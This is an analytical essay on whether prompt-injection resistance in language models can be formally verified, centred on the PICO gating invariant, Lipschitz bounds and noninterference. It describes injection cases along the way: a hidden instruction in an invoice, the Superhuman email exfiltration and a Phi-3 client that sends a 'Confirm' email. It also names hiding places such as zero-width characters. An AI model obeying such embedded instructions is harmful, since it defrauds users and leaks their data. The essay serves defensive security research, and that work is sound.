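# Can approximate output invariance under adversarial input be verified for neural networks?

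## The invariant and what verifying it would mean

Companies build assistants by giving a large language model instructions together with material to work on, such as an email to summarise, a web page to search or a document to translate. The model receives all of it as one sequence of text, and nothing in the sequence forces it to treat only the instructions as instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a model under prompt injection as one that follows instructions embedded in the content it reads as if the user had given them.

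Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise an invoice. The email contains text, hidden from the employee, that instructs the assistant to add an urgent item to its summary saying the supplier has new bank details. If the model complies, the employee reads the attacker's sentence in what looks like an ordinary summary, and may pay the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the security firm Barracuda described an invoice email of this kind in October 2026. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a worse outcome. A user asked the email product Superhuman to summarise recent mail, and one hostile message caused it to send the content of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's online form.

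Defenders can filter suspicious text, train the model on known attacks, or add warnings to its instructions, and then count how many attacks still work. It would be better to have a guarantee that the model behaves as its trusted instructions specify, whatever the attacker writes. Verifying such a property means showing that it holds for every input in a stated set, rather than testing some of them.

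### The PICO construction

Goertzel and Yibelo (2025), in *PICO*, wrote such a guarantee as an equation. PICO (Prompt Isolation and Cybersecurity Oversight) is a proposed design for a language model that processes trusted text, S, and untrusted text, U, separately before combining them. In PICO, S is the system prompt, the standing instructions of the system's owner, and U is whatever the user types. In the invoice example, the employee is honest, so the employee's request belongs with S and the email is U.

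An encoder E_S turns S into a list of numbers, E_S(S), which represents the trusted instructions inside the network. A separate encoder E_U does the same for U. The trusted encoder never receives U, and its weights stay frozen while the rest of the network trains, so no email can alter E_S(S). A gate α(U), a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from U, then sets how much weight the trusted representation gets in the mixture:

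F(S,U) = α(U) E_S(S) + [1 − α(U)] E_U(U)

A decoder D turns the mixture F(S,U) into output. The mixture excludes the email when the gate is 1 and the system prompt when the gate is 0. Goertzel and Yibelo add two detector scores that rise when U looks adversarial. One comes from a model trained to recognise attacks and the other from a database of linked facts about cybersecurity. The final gate is the largest of the base gate and the two scores. A high score from either detector can therefore remove the email from the mixture, and no other component can lower the gate, so a single false positive can discard a legitimate email.

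The invariant is the requirement that, for every adversarial U,

F(S,U) ≈ E_S(S), and consequently D(F(S,U)) ≈ D(E_S(S)).

Goertzel and Yibelo write a slightly longer version, F(S,U) ≈ F(S,U′) ≈ E_S(S), where U′ is a manipulated version of U. Taken literally, this puts the output for the unmanipulated email close to E_S(S) too, so the model would disregard honest mail. That conflicts with their requirement elsewhere that outputs for benign inputs stay close to E_U(U). The sensible reading restricts the invariant to adversarial inputs, which requires a definition of "adversarial". PICO describes manipulation as an attempt to override S, but this depends on the sender's intention, and the network receives only the text. A security trainer might forward a sample attack for summary that is word for word the same as a real one.

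The invariant may also not be the right property to want, because it is very easy to satisfy. If the gate is fixed at 1, F(S,U) equals E_S(S) exactly for every U, because the model ignores everything it is sent. Even with a working gate, the model's reply to a hostile email should approximate its reply to no email at all. In PICO's worked example that reply is a one-line refusal, so an employee who needed the invoice summarised would be protected from the attack but would not get the summary. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) says the defender should want a model that neither executes instructions it finds in the data nor suppresses instruction-like content that the task requires. The invariant covers only the first of these aims, so a proof of it would matter only for a system that has also been shown to be useful on honest inputs.

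PICO is a proposal, and Goertzel and Yibelo report no experiments. Their case studies are hypothetical, their code is pseudocode, and they leave "rigorous empirical evaluation" to future work. They prove the invariant from assumptions about the gate, the encoders and the decoder, but they report no trained model that satisfies those assumptions.

### Two older properties of the same shape

Researchers who verify image classifiers work with a close relative of the invariant. A classifier assigns a label to an image, and a change too small for a person to notice can sometimes flip the label. A classifier is *locally robust* at an input x, with radius r, if it gives the same label to every input within distance r of x:

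for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, label(x′) = label(x).

Here the original image is the trusted input and the change to it is the untrusted input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) states the property for a whole set of images and measures distance by adding up the changes to all the pixels. It also lists a fairness property that is even closer to the case of prompts. A network that decides on loans must make the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity. If S is the features that stay fixed and U is the sensitive features, which vary freely, this is invariance under untrusted input with a tolerance of zero.

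Bollig proves that questions of this sort are decidable for networks made of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each layer of such a network translates into a formula about sums and inequalities of real numbers, and an algorithm can determine whether any given formula of this kind is true. A small ReLU network can therefore be verified in principle. However, the algorithm may take too long to be useful, and the theorem does not cover the attention layers of a language model, which contain exponentials.

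The other related property comes from the security of shared computers. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called one group of users *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Their formal test compares the output after a sequence w of commands by any of the users with the output after the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. G does not interfere with group G′ if, for every w, each user in G′ sees the same output in both cases. For example, if Alice reads a file, Mallory issues a write command, and Alice reads the file again, noninterference requires Alice's second reading to be the same as it would be with Mallory's command deleted.

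If the hostile email takes the place of Mallory's commands, the comparison is almost the one in PICO, which compares a run with U, giving F(S,U), with the result that S fixes alone, E_S(S). More recent work usually compares two runs that differ only in one class of inputs, and much of it is concerned with secrecy. Dongol's version varies the user's private data and requires the attacker's view to stay the same. For the invoice attack, the attacker's text varies instead, and the assistant's behaviour has to stay the same. The same logic applies, but a proof of secrecy does not establish this property, because an assistant may leak nothing and still insert false bank details.

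These properties compare runs, so a single output can't show whether they hold. PICO's form has a practical advantage because, once S is fixed, E_S(S) is a constant that a tester can compute once and compare with every F(S,U). If all of these outputs lie within ε of that constant, then by the triangle inequality any two of them lie within 2ε of each other. The converse fails, because a network that answers every email with the same harmful sentence is perfectly invariant across emails but far from the trusted result.

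Exact noninterference is too strict for most useful software that acts on messages. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that replies to meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. Noninterference rules this assistant out, even though the disclosure is intended. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) loosens the requirement. It specifies which outputs are bad, what information the model may take from untrusted text, and a number ε. For any efficient attacker, the probability of a bad output under the attacker's text may then differ by at most ε from the probability under a harmless text that carries the same permitted information. A summary can therefore depend on the amount of the invoice but not on an order to announce new bank details. For a summariser this looks like a better target than PICO's, because it compares the attacker's email with an honest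 email rather than with no email. However, somebody must write down which outputs are bad and which information is permitted for each task.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The model resists prompt injection" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Let d(U) be the difference between D(F(S,U)) and D(E_S(S)), on a measure the parties have agreed on, and let ε be the tolerance, the largest difference at which the two still count as approximately equal.

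- A *universal claim*: for every U in the set A, d(U) ≤ ε.
- A *statistical claim*: if U comes at random from the distribution P, then d(U) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − p.
- A *search report*: for every U in T, the finite list of inputs that somebody tried, d(U) ≤ ε.

Only the universal claim matches the invariant. Supporting it requires either a mathematical proof or a check of every member of A. For text, checking every member is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) allows about 10^94 different texts of just 20 tokens. A proof has to cover enormous numbers of inputs in one step. A single U in A with d(U) > ε is enough to refute the claim.

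Random sampling supports the statistical claim. If 3,000 independent draws from P produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the probability of failure under P is below 0.1%. This guarantee may be enough for accidental faults, but attackers search for failures instead of drawing emails from P, and once they find a rare failure, it is as useful to them as a common one.

A search report requires only a record of the search, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* uses fixed attack texts, which the attacker chooses before seeing any output. An attacker who can revise the text after each reply has far more attacks to try. Dongol cites work in which attacks adapted to the defence got past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and concludes that benchmarks of known attacks cannot show that no attack succeeds. Alpay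 and Alpay likewise say that a violation measured on their own benchmark establishes insecurity, but that finding none does not establish security in general.

Suppose A contains a million emails, exactly one of which breaks the invariant. The universal claim is then false, but the statistical claim, with P uniform over A, is true for p equal to one in a million. A tester who tries 10,000 of the emails at random has a 99% chance of finding no violation. The universal claim implies the statistical claim for any distribution confined to A, and it also implies that no search inside A will find a violation. Neither the statistical claim nor a search that finds no violation implies the universal claim.

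### Sound, complete, counterexample, certificate

The vocabulary of verification is easiest to pick up on a network small enough to check by hand. Let the untrusted input be one number u between −1 and 1, let the trusted result be 0, and let the network compute

f(u) = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u).

This is the absolute value of u, so the output never exceeds 1. A verifier that bounds each part separately would get a looser bound. ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The statement "f(u) is at most 2 for every u in the set" is a *certificate*, a proved bound on the network's behaviour. Other certificates, unlike this one, hold only with a stated confidence.

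The property to verify is that f(u) stays within ε of 0. For ε = 2, the certificate proves it, so the verifier returns "yes". For ε = 1.5, the property is also true, but a bound of 2 is too loose to prove it, so the verifier returns "unknown". This verifier is *sound*, because it never reports a false property as true, but it is not *complete*, because it leaves some cases undecided however long it runs. A complete verifier decides every case if it has enough time. Here it could split the inputs at zero, use f(u) = −u on the left and f(u) = u on the right, and compute the exact maximum of 1.

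For ε = 0.8 the property is false, and u = 0.9 is a *counterexample*, an input in the set for which the property fails. Testing only −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives outputs of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. A method that declares the property true from these correct measurements is unsound.

### What a claim has to fix

Claims about language models have no standard form. *Foundations of Language Model Security*, the description of a 2026 NeurIPS workshop, notes that the field still lacks shared formal definitions comparable to differential privacy, the standard that limits how much any one person's data can shift a published result. Each claim therefore needs its own definition, which a reader can check for four items: the input set, the quantity compared, the tolerance, and the exact system tested.

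*On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines the input set precisely. For a piece of untrusted content u, C(u) is the set of all variants that an attacker can make by inserting instructions at one designated place while leaving the original content intact. This definition is narrow, since an attacker who sends a hostile invoice controls the whole email. It also matters which characters the set allows. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the Barracuda research lists HTML comments, invisible styled text, encoded data and zero-width characters among the places where instructions can be hidden, and a set that contains only visible text would leave out most of these.

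The quantity compared might be the internal representation F(S,U), the decoder's output, or a yes-or-no event such as whether a forbidden string appears. Alpay and Alpay test for exact strings, which makes violations unambiguous but misses paraphrases of the secret. In one of Dongol's examples, the verdict depends on what the attacker can observe. The agent may send only a reply whose exact wording the user has approved. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing extra, but one who can also time them learns whether a private value equals the approved reply. The tolerance matters just as much, because "≈" is neither true nor false until someone sets a numerical threshold, and two summaries that differ in one digit of a bank account number are close on most measures of text.

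Goguen and Meseguer insisted that, besides proving a design secure, someone must verify that the code satisfies the design. PICO's pseudocode does not match its equations. In the equations, the decoder receives only F(S,U), but in the pseudocode it receives both encoded streams and merges them internally with a learned weight that, in Goertzel and Yibelo's words, "typically favors the system prompt". A proof about the equations therefore does not automatically apply to the program. A deployed assistant also includes software outside the network. Willison traces the Superhuman leak to a rule in the surrounding application, which an analysis of the network's weights would not have covered. The rule allowed images to load from a Google domain, where an online form would store any data contained in the image's address.

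## What the original proof shows and what it assumes

Goertzel and Yibelo support the invariant with three theorems, which they introduce by saying there is "nothing terribly deep here". The algebra is correct and takes a few lines. Whether the theorems apply to a real model depends almost entirely on their assumptions.

### The three theorems

Two assumptions apply throughout. The decoder D has a finite *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most L times that distance. The two encodings also never lie further apart than a fixed number G. In symbols, where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers,

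‖D(z₁) − D(z₂)‖ ≤ L ‖z₁ − z₂‖ for all z₁ and z₂, and ‖E_U(U) − E_S(S)‖ ≤ G for all S and U.

The invariance theorem starts from the definition of the mixture and subtracts E_S(S) from both sides:

F(S,U) − E_S(S) = α E_S(S) + (1 − α) E_U(U) − E_S(S) = (1 − α) [E_U(U) − E_S(S)].

The mixture therefore lies on the straight line between the two encodings, at most (1 − α)G from the trusted one. If the gate α is at least 1 − ε/G on every adversarial input, then 1 − α is at most ε/G, and the mixture is within ε of the trusted encoding. The decoder increases this distance by a factor of at most L, so the output is within Lε of the trusted output.

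The detection theorem weakens the condition on the gate. It assumes that, for each adversarial input, at least one of the two detector scores reaches 1 − δ with probability at least 1 − γ. Since the final gate is the largest of the base gate and the two scores, it reaches 1 − δ whenever either score does. The mixture therefore lies within δG of E_S(S) with probability at least 1 − γ.

The theorem about benign inputs instead measures distance from the untrusted encoding, E_U(U). Subtracting this encoding from the mixture gives F(S,U) − E_U(U) = α [E_S(S) − E_U(U)]. If the gate α is at most η on every benign input, the mixture lies within ηG of E_U(U), and the output lies within LηG of D(E_U(U)).

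This requirement is demanding. With G = 10 and ε = 0.1, the gate must be at least 0.99 on every attack, and if L = 100, the output can still move by Lε = 10. A language model's output is a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token, and in the simplest setting the model picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the top token leads the runner-up by 2 logits under the trusted input alone. If each logit can move by Lε, the top token's may fall and the runner-up's may rise by that amount, so the lead is safe only if 2Lε is below 2. That requires ε below 0.01 and a gate above 0.999. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule: the input can safely move by the lead divided by 2L if distance is the largest change in any coordinate, or by the lead divided by √2·L if distance is Euclidean. With Euclidean distance, the gate in this example must exceed about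 0.9986.

The condition has to hold for every token in the reply, so the token with the smallest logit lead over the runner-up determines how large the gate must be. If that lead is only 0.02 logits in the trusted reply, the gate has to exceed 0.99999.

By the same arithmetic, if the gate may rise to η = 0.2 on honest emails, the output is only guaranteed to stay within LηG = 200 of its target, which is useless when the top token's lead is 2. Guaranteeing the top token requires η below 0.001. In this example, a gate that provides both guarantees must therefore stay below 0.001 on every honest email and above 0.999 on every hostile one.

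### The gate condition assumes a working detector

The hypothesis of the invariance theorem covers every adversarial input, although PICO never defines "adversarial". Under any definition, the hypothesis requires a detector that misses none of them. Goertzel and Yibelo propose to train the gate on attack examples and with reinforcement learning, but neither method guarantees that the gate will detect every adversarial input. Anyone with a perfect detector could delete the flagged emails before they reached the model. The model would then produce exactly the trusted result, and nobody would need to know G or L.

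Past detectors for image classifiers give little reason to accept this assumption. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes ways to evade ten proposed detectors of manipulated images, and many of these detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in use.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a result that helps explain the difficulty. Suppose a system answers a clean input x correctly and, for every altered version within distance r of x, either answers correctly or rejects the input. Then one can build a classifier that never rejects and is still correct for every alteration within r/2. The classifier first runs the original system on the altered input and keeps any answer it gives. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within r/2 of that input for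 one the system accepts. The search must succeed because x itself is in that range. Any input it finds is within r/2 + r/2 = r of x, so the system's answer there is correct.

The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr therefore uses the construction to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers knew how to build.

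His theorem holds for any measure of distance, including the number of words changed. If a PICO system answered honest emails correctly and refused or correctly answered every version with up to 20 changed words, a slow search could turn it into a system that answers correctly despite 10 changed words. Refusing attacks is therefore not an easy substitute for answering correctly despite them. The comparison with the state of the art comes from images, so it does not show that the same claim would be implausible for email.

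The detection theorem also requires a detector that never misses if the network gives the same email the same score every time, as a network with fixed weights normally does. The theorem allows the detector to miss with probability γ, but this condition applies to each adversarial input separately. Such a network detects any given email with probability either 0 or 1, and because γ is below 1, the probability must be 1 for every adversarial email.

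Goertzel and Yibelo do not specify the source of randomness needed to make their probability meaningful. If the emails are drawn at random from some distribution, the result is only a statistical claim and offers little protection against an attacker who has studied the detector.

Randomness inside the detector, such as fresh noise on each run, would be more useful, because the guarantee could hold even for an email that the attacker chose with full knowledge of the design. However, somebody would have to prove the detection rate for every such email, and the attacker could send the same one repeatedly. If a detector misses an email 1% of the time, independently on each run, an attacker who sends 100 copies has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

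### The gap between the encodings

G is the length of E_U(U) − E_S(S), which is defined only if both encodings are vectors in the same space. PICO introduces them as members of two different spaces, and later assigns them separate position codes so that they end up in "distinct subspaces". Putting both in one larger space repairs the definition, but if the two subspaces are perpendicular, G² equals ‖E_S(S)‖² + ‖E_U(U)‖², so G is never smaller than the length of the trusted encoding. Separating the channels in this way raises G, which raises the gate that the theorem requires.

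Length is another difficulty, because a system prompt of 200 tokens and an email of 2,000 produce arrays of different sizes. To handle this, PICO's pseudocode has the decoder retrieve information from each channel, then mixes the two results. The information retrieved from the system prompt then depends on the decoder's query. In a decoder with several such layers, a small contribution from the email in one layer alters the query in the next, so the trusted term in the mixture is no longer the constant that the theorems assume.

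A finite G is still the easiest assumption to satisfy. If the designer rescales both encodings to length at most R, the triangle inequality gives G ≤ 2R. Without such a limit, G can be very large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports that the largest single internal value in a standard 145-million-parameter language model was 148,480, compared with 14 in the most tightly constrained version. If G were 148,480 and ε were 0.1, the gate would have to be within about 7 × 10⁻⁷ of 1.

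### The Lipschitz constant of a transformer

The remaining assumption is that L is finite and, for the guarantee to be useful, small. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. This upper bound is easy to calculate but grows very quickly as layers are added. If each of 32 layers can triple a difference, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵, even if the network doesn't amplify differences between actual inputs by anything close to that much.

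A more basic problem for transformers, the networks behind current language models, is that a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). The layer compares each token with the others by multiplying their lists of numbers together, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens.

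The argument is easy to follow with one number per token. Suppose there are three tokens with values u, t and −t, and the score between two tokens is the product of their values. At u = 0, all the scores for the first token are zero, so it weights the three tokens equally and its output is their mean, 0. If u rises slightly, weight shifts from −t to t, and the output changes at a rate of (1 + 2t²)/3 per unit of u. That rate is 67 when t is 10, and 6,667 when t is 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so no single L bounds it for all inputs.

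A decoder built from standard attention therefore does not satisfy Goertzel and Yibelo's assumption, because they require it to hold for all z₁ and z₂. The problem is less serious if inputs are restricted to a bounded set. Kim and colleagues point out that attention then has a finite constant, though its value depends on the size of the set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs, and these form a bounded set. According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), the constant of one attention layer on a bounded set grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so a text 100 times longer could raise the upper bound for each layer tenfold.

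PICO's proof also assumes more than it needs. For a given system prompt, the theorem compares the decoder's output at E_S(S) only with its outputs at points within ε of E_S(S), so the constant only has to hold within that ball. This local constant may be far smaller than one that covers every possible input, but someone would still have to compute it for the particular decoder.

The alternative is to train a transformer to have a known Lipschitz constant from the start. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* does this by changing the attention layers and by capping, after every training step, how much each weight matrix can magnify its input. On Shakespeare text, a model with about 2 million parameters and a constant below 2 predicted 60% of next tokens correctly. It also had a lower prediction error than a common baseline, although that baseline may not have been carefully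 tuned. The results for the 145-million-parameter models, trained on internet text, were much less encouraging.

| Model | Proved upper bound on L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 39.4% |
| Matrix norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Matrix norms capped at 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer, an earlier Lipschitz design | 10^130 | 30.1% |
| Matrix norms capped at 16, four times the training text | 10^264 | 39.5% |

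Putting these bounds into the example with a 2-logit lead and G = 10 gives only a rough idea of what they imply, because they use a different measure of distance. With L = 10, the gate has to exceed 0.99, which seems attainable, but the model is right about half as often as the baseline. With L = 10^264, the gate has to be within 10^−265 of 1. The only number that close to 1 in double-precision arithmetic is 1 itself, and with the gate at 1 the email has no influence.

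The enormous numbers are upper bounds, and the true constants may be far smaller. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* notes that the observed internal values stayed small. Newhouse (2025), in *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, reported the same accuracies of 60%, 21% and 39.4% with bounds of 4, 600 and 10^274. One bound moves from 600 to 10 between two accounts of very similar experiments, so it should not be read as a physical property of the model. It still matters for a proof, which can use only an established bound.

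A small L is also not enough on its own. Dividing all the logits by 100 reduces a decoder's L from 100 to 1, but it also shrinks the 2-logit lead to 0.02, so the gate has to be exactly as high as before. The quantity to improve is the lead divided by L. Brau and colleagues stress that a network with a small Lipschitz constant also needs training that widens its leads, or its certificates will be correct but close to zero. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer with certificates comparable in size to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images. Theoretical work continues, for instance in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026).

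### The gate has to be steep

So far the security condition and the usefulness condition have each stood alone. Together they constrain the gate further. Take a benign email U and an adversarial email U′, and let d be the distance between them in whatever representation the gate reads. The theorems require α(U′) ≥ 1 − ε/G and α(U) ≤ η, so the gate must rise by at least 1 − ε/G − η over a distance d. If L_α is the gate's own Lipschitz constant, then

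L_α ≥ (1 − ε/G − η) / d.

With ε/G = 0.01, η = 0.2 and d = 0.05, the constant must be at least 0.79/0.05 = 15.8. The designer cannot avoid this by using detector scores. The final gate is the maximum of three functions, and a maximum is never steeper than the steepest function in it, so at least one of the three must have a constant of 15.8 or more.

A neural network can have a Lipschitz constant of 15.8, but that constant alone guarantees a high gate value only very close to a known attack. If the gate equals 1 at the known attack U′, it is guaranteed to stay above 0.99 only within a distance of 0.01/15.8, or about 0.0006, which is roughly one-eightieth of the distance to the benign email. The gate may stay high over a much wider region and drop sharply at its edge, but showing this requires computing a lower bound on the gate throughout the region.

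The result then depends on how close hostile and honest emails can be. "Please pay the account on file" and "Please pay the account below" differ by only a couple of words. A designer could train the encoder to place such pairs far apart, which would allow a gentler gate but require a steep encoder. If the two texts are identical, as when a security trainer forwards a real attack as a sample, d is zero and no gate that uses only the text can satisfy both conditions. Giving the gate trustworthy information about the sender would separate the two cases, but in PICO the gate depends on U alone. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) uses a related continuity argument to reach a broader impossibility result about programs that rewrite prompts before they reach a model.

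### The trusted result is the wrong target

Even if all these assumptions held, the assistant would answer a hostile invoice as if it had received no invoice. Suppose an attacker hides the same sentence in two invoices, one for £400 and one for £900, and let m be the distance between their correct summaries on some measure. Under the invariant, both outputs lie within Lε of the same result, D(E_S(S)), so they lie within 2Lε of each other. By the triangle inequality, at least one output is therefore at least m/2 − Lε from its correct summary. A smaller ε strengthens the security guarantee but also raises this lower bound on the error.

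PICO's target for benign inputs has the opposite defect, because a gate of 0 gives the decoder the invoice without the employee's request, and the decoder needs both to summarise the invoice as instructed. A gate of 0.5 passes both to the decoder, but the theorems then guarantee only that the mixture is within G/2 of either target.

A better comparison is with the same invoice minus the hidden sentence. Write c for the clean document and c̃ for the version with the injection. The requirement becomes

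D(F(S,c̃)) ≈ D(F(S,c)).

*RAISED* (2026) proposes a training method for assistants that use software tools, with a goal of this kind. The defended model, given the injected text, should behave as the undefended model does on the clean text. A model can't meet this goal by ignoring every document, because its behavior would not match that of the undefended model, which has read c. *RAISED* also measures "utility under attack", the share of injected cases in which the user's original task still succeeds. An assistant that refuses whenever it detects an attack scores zero on this measure, even if no attack works.

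Other work on prompt injection judges success in a similar way. *On Task, Off Track* still uses the original task to decide whether the result is correct after an injection, because the attacker's instruction does not change what the user asked for. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a defence that removes the injected tokens before the main model reads the document and keeps the remaining text useful for the task.

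Under the better comparison, PICO's gate does harm. Let α be the gate on the clean document and α′ the gate on the injected one. Rearranging the definition of the mixture gives

F(S,c̃) − F(S,c) = (1 − α′) [E_U(c̃) − E_U(c)] + (α′ − α) [E_S(S) − E_U(c)].

Suppose the gate rises from 0.2 to 0.99 when it detects the injection, and the clean encoding lies at a distance of 10 from the trusted one, with G = 10 as before. The last term then has length 0.79 × 10 = 7.9. The term before it has length at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, because both document encodings lie within 10 of E_S(S). The gate's response to the injection therefore moves the mixture at least 7.7 away from where it should be. To keep the difference small without shutting out the clean document, the gate should hardly react, and the encoder E_U should produce nearly the same result with or without the hidden sentence. PICO's theorems assume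 only that E_U's output stays within G of the trusted encoding, which does not ensure that the two results are that similar.

The better comparison needs a clean version of the document. A tester can create pairs by inserting sentences into clean documents, but when an attacker writes the entire email, there is no clean version. Alpay and Alpay's comparison with a harmless email that carries the same permitted information suits that case better. Dangerous sentences also don't always contain instructions. If a fraudulent invoice states the wrong account number, a faithful summary will repeat it, and the employee will have to check the number with the supplier.

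## How much difference counts as approximately equal

PICO's invariant requires approximate equality (≈) between two lists of numbers inside the network, which the employee never sees. The decoder uses the mixture F(S,U) to compute a logit for each possible next token, converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. It repeats this until the response is complete, and the surrounding software may turn that response into an action, such as sending an email. The property can be defined to require approximate equality at any of these stages, but closeness at one stage does not guarantee closeness at the next.

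### From hidden numbers to actions

Small changes in the logits cause only small changes in the probabilities. The model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so if no logit moves by more than 0.1, no probability changes by more than a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. Requiring the logits to be close can be too strict, because adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

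A small difference can become a large one under *greedy decoding*, where the model always picks the most probable token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same questions through the same models on different hardware and found that replies diverged where two tokens were nearly tied. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". Neither probability had moved by more than about three percentage points, but the model wrote a different word and the rest of the reply continued from it. If the model had sampled tokens at random with these probabilities, it would have behaved almost identically in the two runs.

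A small difference in text can also make a large difference in what a system does. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client that ran on Phi-3, a small language model. The model was told to summarise the user's emails and never to obey requests in them. One email about a team-building event asked the recipient to send back a message with the subject "Confirm", and the model's output included a command to send it. By most measures of text, a summary with that extra line is close to the same summary without it, even though the extra line causes an email to be sent.

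Large differences in text may also have no effect on actions. Alpay and Alpay define an action violation as any proposed action that is not on the policy's list of permitted actions for the current request. By that definition, two summaries that share almost no words are equally safe if neither proposes a forbidden action. Defining ≈ by action violations works well when the main worry is what an assistant does, but poorly for the invoice attack, where the harm comes from a sentence that the employee reads.

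### Distances between distributions

A language model that samples its output has a distribution over responses, so comparing single responses can mislead. The most useful distance for security is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P,Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

For the two runs above, the distance between the next-token distributions is about 0.03. If the distance between two distributions of whole responses is 0.03, the probability of any event defined by the response, such as "the summary mentions new bank details" or "the software sends an email", differs by at most 3 percentage points. This holds even for events that nobody thought of when writing the specification. A small distance doesn't protect greedy decoding, because a greedy decoder picks the most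 probable token instead of sampling.

The other common measure is *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

KL divergence is about 0.002 in the "know" and "have" example. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2), which is 0.032 here, barely above the true distance. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the order of the two distributions matters for rare events. Suppose a forbidden action has probability one in a billion under the trusted input and one in a thousand under attack. The total variation distance is about 0.001, the same as if a common word's probability had risen by that amount. KL divergence is about 0.013 with the attacked distribution first and 0.001 with the trusted one first. A tester who wants to detect new behaviour should therefore put the attacked distribution first.

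### Small differences add up

Suppose that the hostile email changes the next-token distribution by a total variation distance of at most 0.001, whatever text the model has written so far. Imagine generating two replies side by side, one with the email and one without. It is possible to coordinate the random draws so that the two replies take the same token with probability at least 0.999 at each step, as long as they have agreed until then. They agree for 500 tokens with probability at least 0.999^500, so the distance between the distributions of whole replies is at most

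1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

An attack can reach this limit. Suppose that at each token the email gives the model a 0.1% chance of starting a sentence about new bank details, which it would otherwise never write. Then 39% of 500-token replies will contain the start of one. To keep the distance for the whole reply below 1%, the distance per token must stay below about 0.002%. Yuan and colleagues let reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, produce up to 32,768 tokens. At that length, the distance per token would have to be below about 0.00003%.

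Many changes of the same size are much less dangerous, and KL divergence shows the difference. The divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If the email only moves the probability of one common word from 50% to 50.1% at every step, the total variation distance per token is again 0.001, but the KL divergence is about 0.000002. Over 500 tokens this adds up to 0.001, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between whole replies to about 2.2%. The divergence for the bank-details attack is infinite when the attacked distribution is the first argument, because the email gives positive probability to a sentence that had none. In a real model the sentence would start with a tiny positive probability, so the divergence would be large but finite. A per-token total variation tolerance of 0.001 therefore allows both replies that are almost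 indistinguishable from the trusted ones and a 39% chance of fraud.

The risk also adds up over repeated attempts, as it did for the detector that missed 1% of attacks. If a verified system permits a forbidden action with probability 0.1% per email, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The tolerance must therefore depend on how many emails the system will read. A limit of 0.001% per attempt keeps the total probability at or below 1% for 1,000 attempts, even if they are not independent, because the chance of at least one success never exceeds the sum of the individual chances.

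### Reading ε as a number of trials

Security researchers had to choose ε years before today's large language models. Exact noninterference is rarely achievable in real systems, so Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky's *Approximate Non-Interference* measures how much two behaviours differ instead of requiring them to be identical.

Their first example is a program that holds a secret number and outputs 0 or 1. It outputs 0 with probability 3/4 if the number is even and 1/4 if it is odd. Both outputs are possible in either case, so the program has no leak under a definition based only on which outputs can occur. An observer who runs the program repeatedly will still learn whether the number is even. Language models need the probabilistic definition for the same reason. The formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a positive probability, so when a model samples from the full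 distribution, every text is possible whatever the email contains.

Di Pierro and colleagues call two programs *ε-confined* when ε is the largest difference in the probability of any single result, across all the observers, or "spies", that the definition admits. They illustrate this with two cash machines, each of which accepts one PIN out of 10,000. For a spy who tries one PIN at random, the probability of any result differs between the machines by at most 1/10,000, so they are not exactly indistinguishable but are close enough for practical use. The value of ε depends on which spies are admitted. For example, a program that reacts to a certain message looks the same as a program that does nothing unless the spy can send messages.

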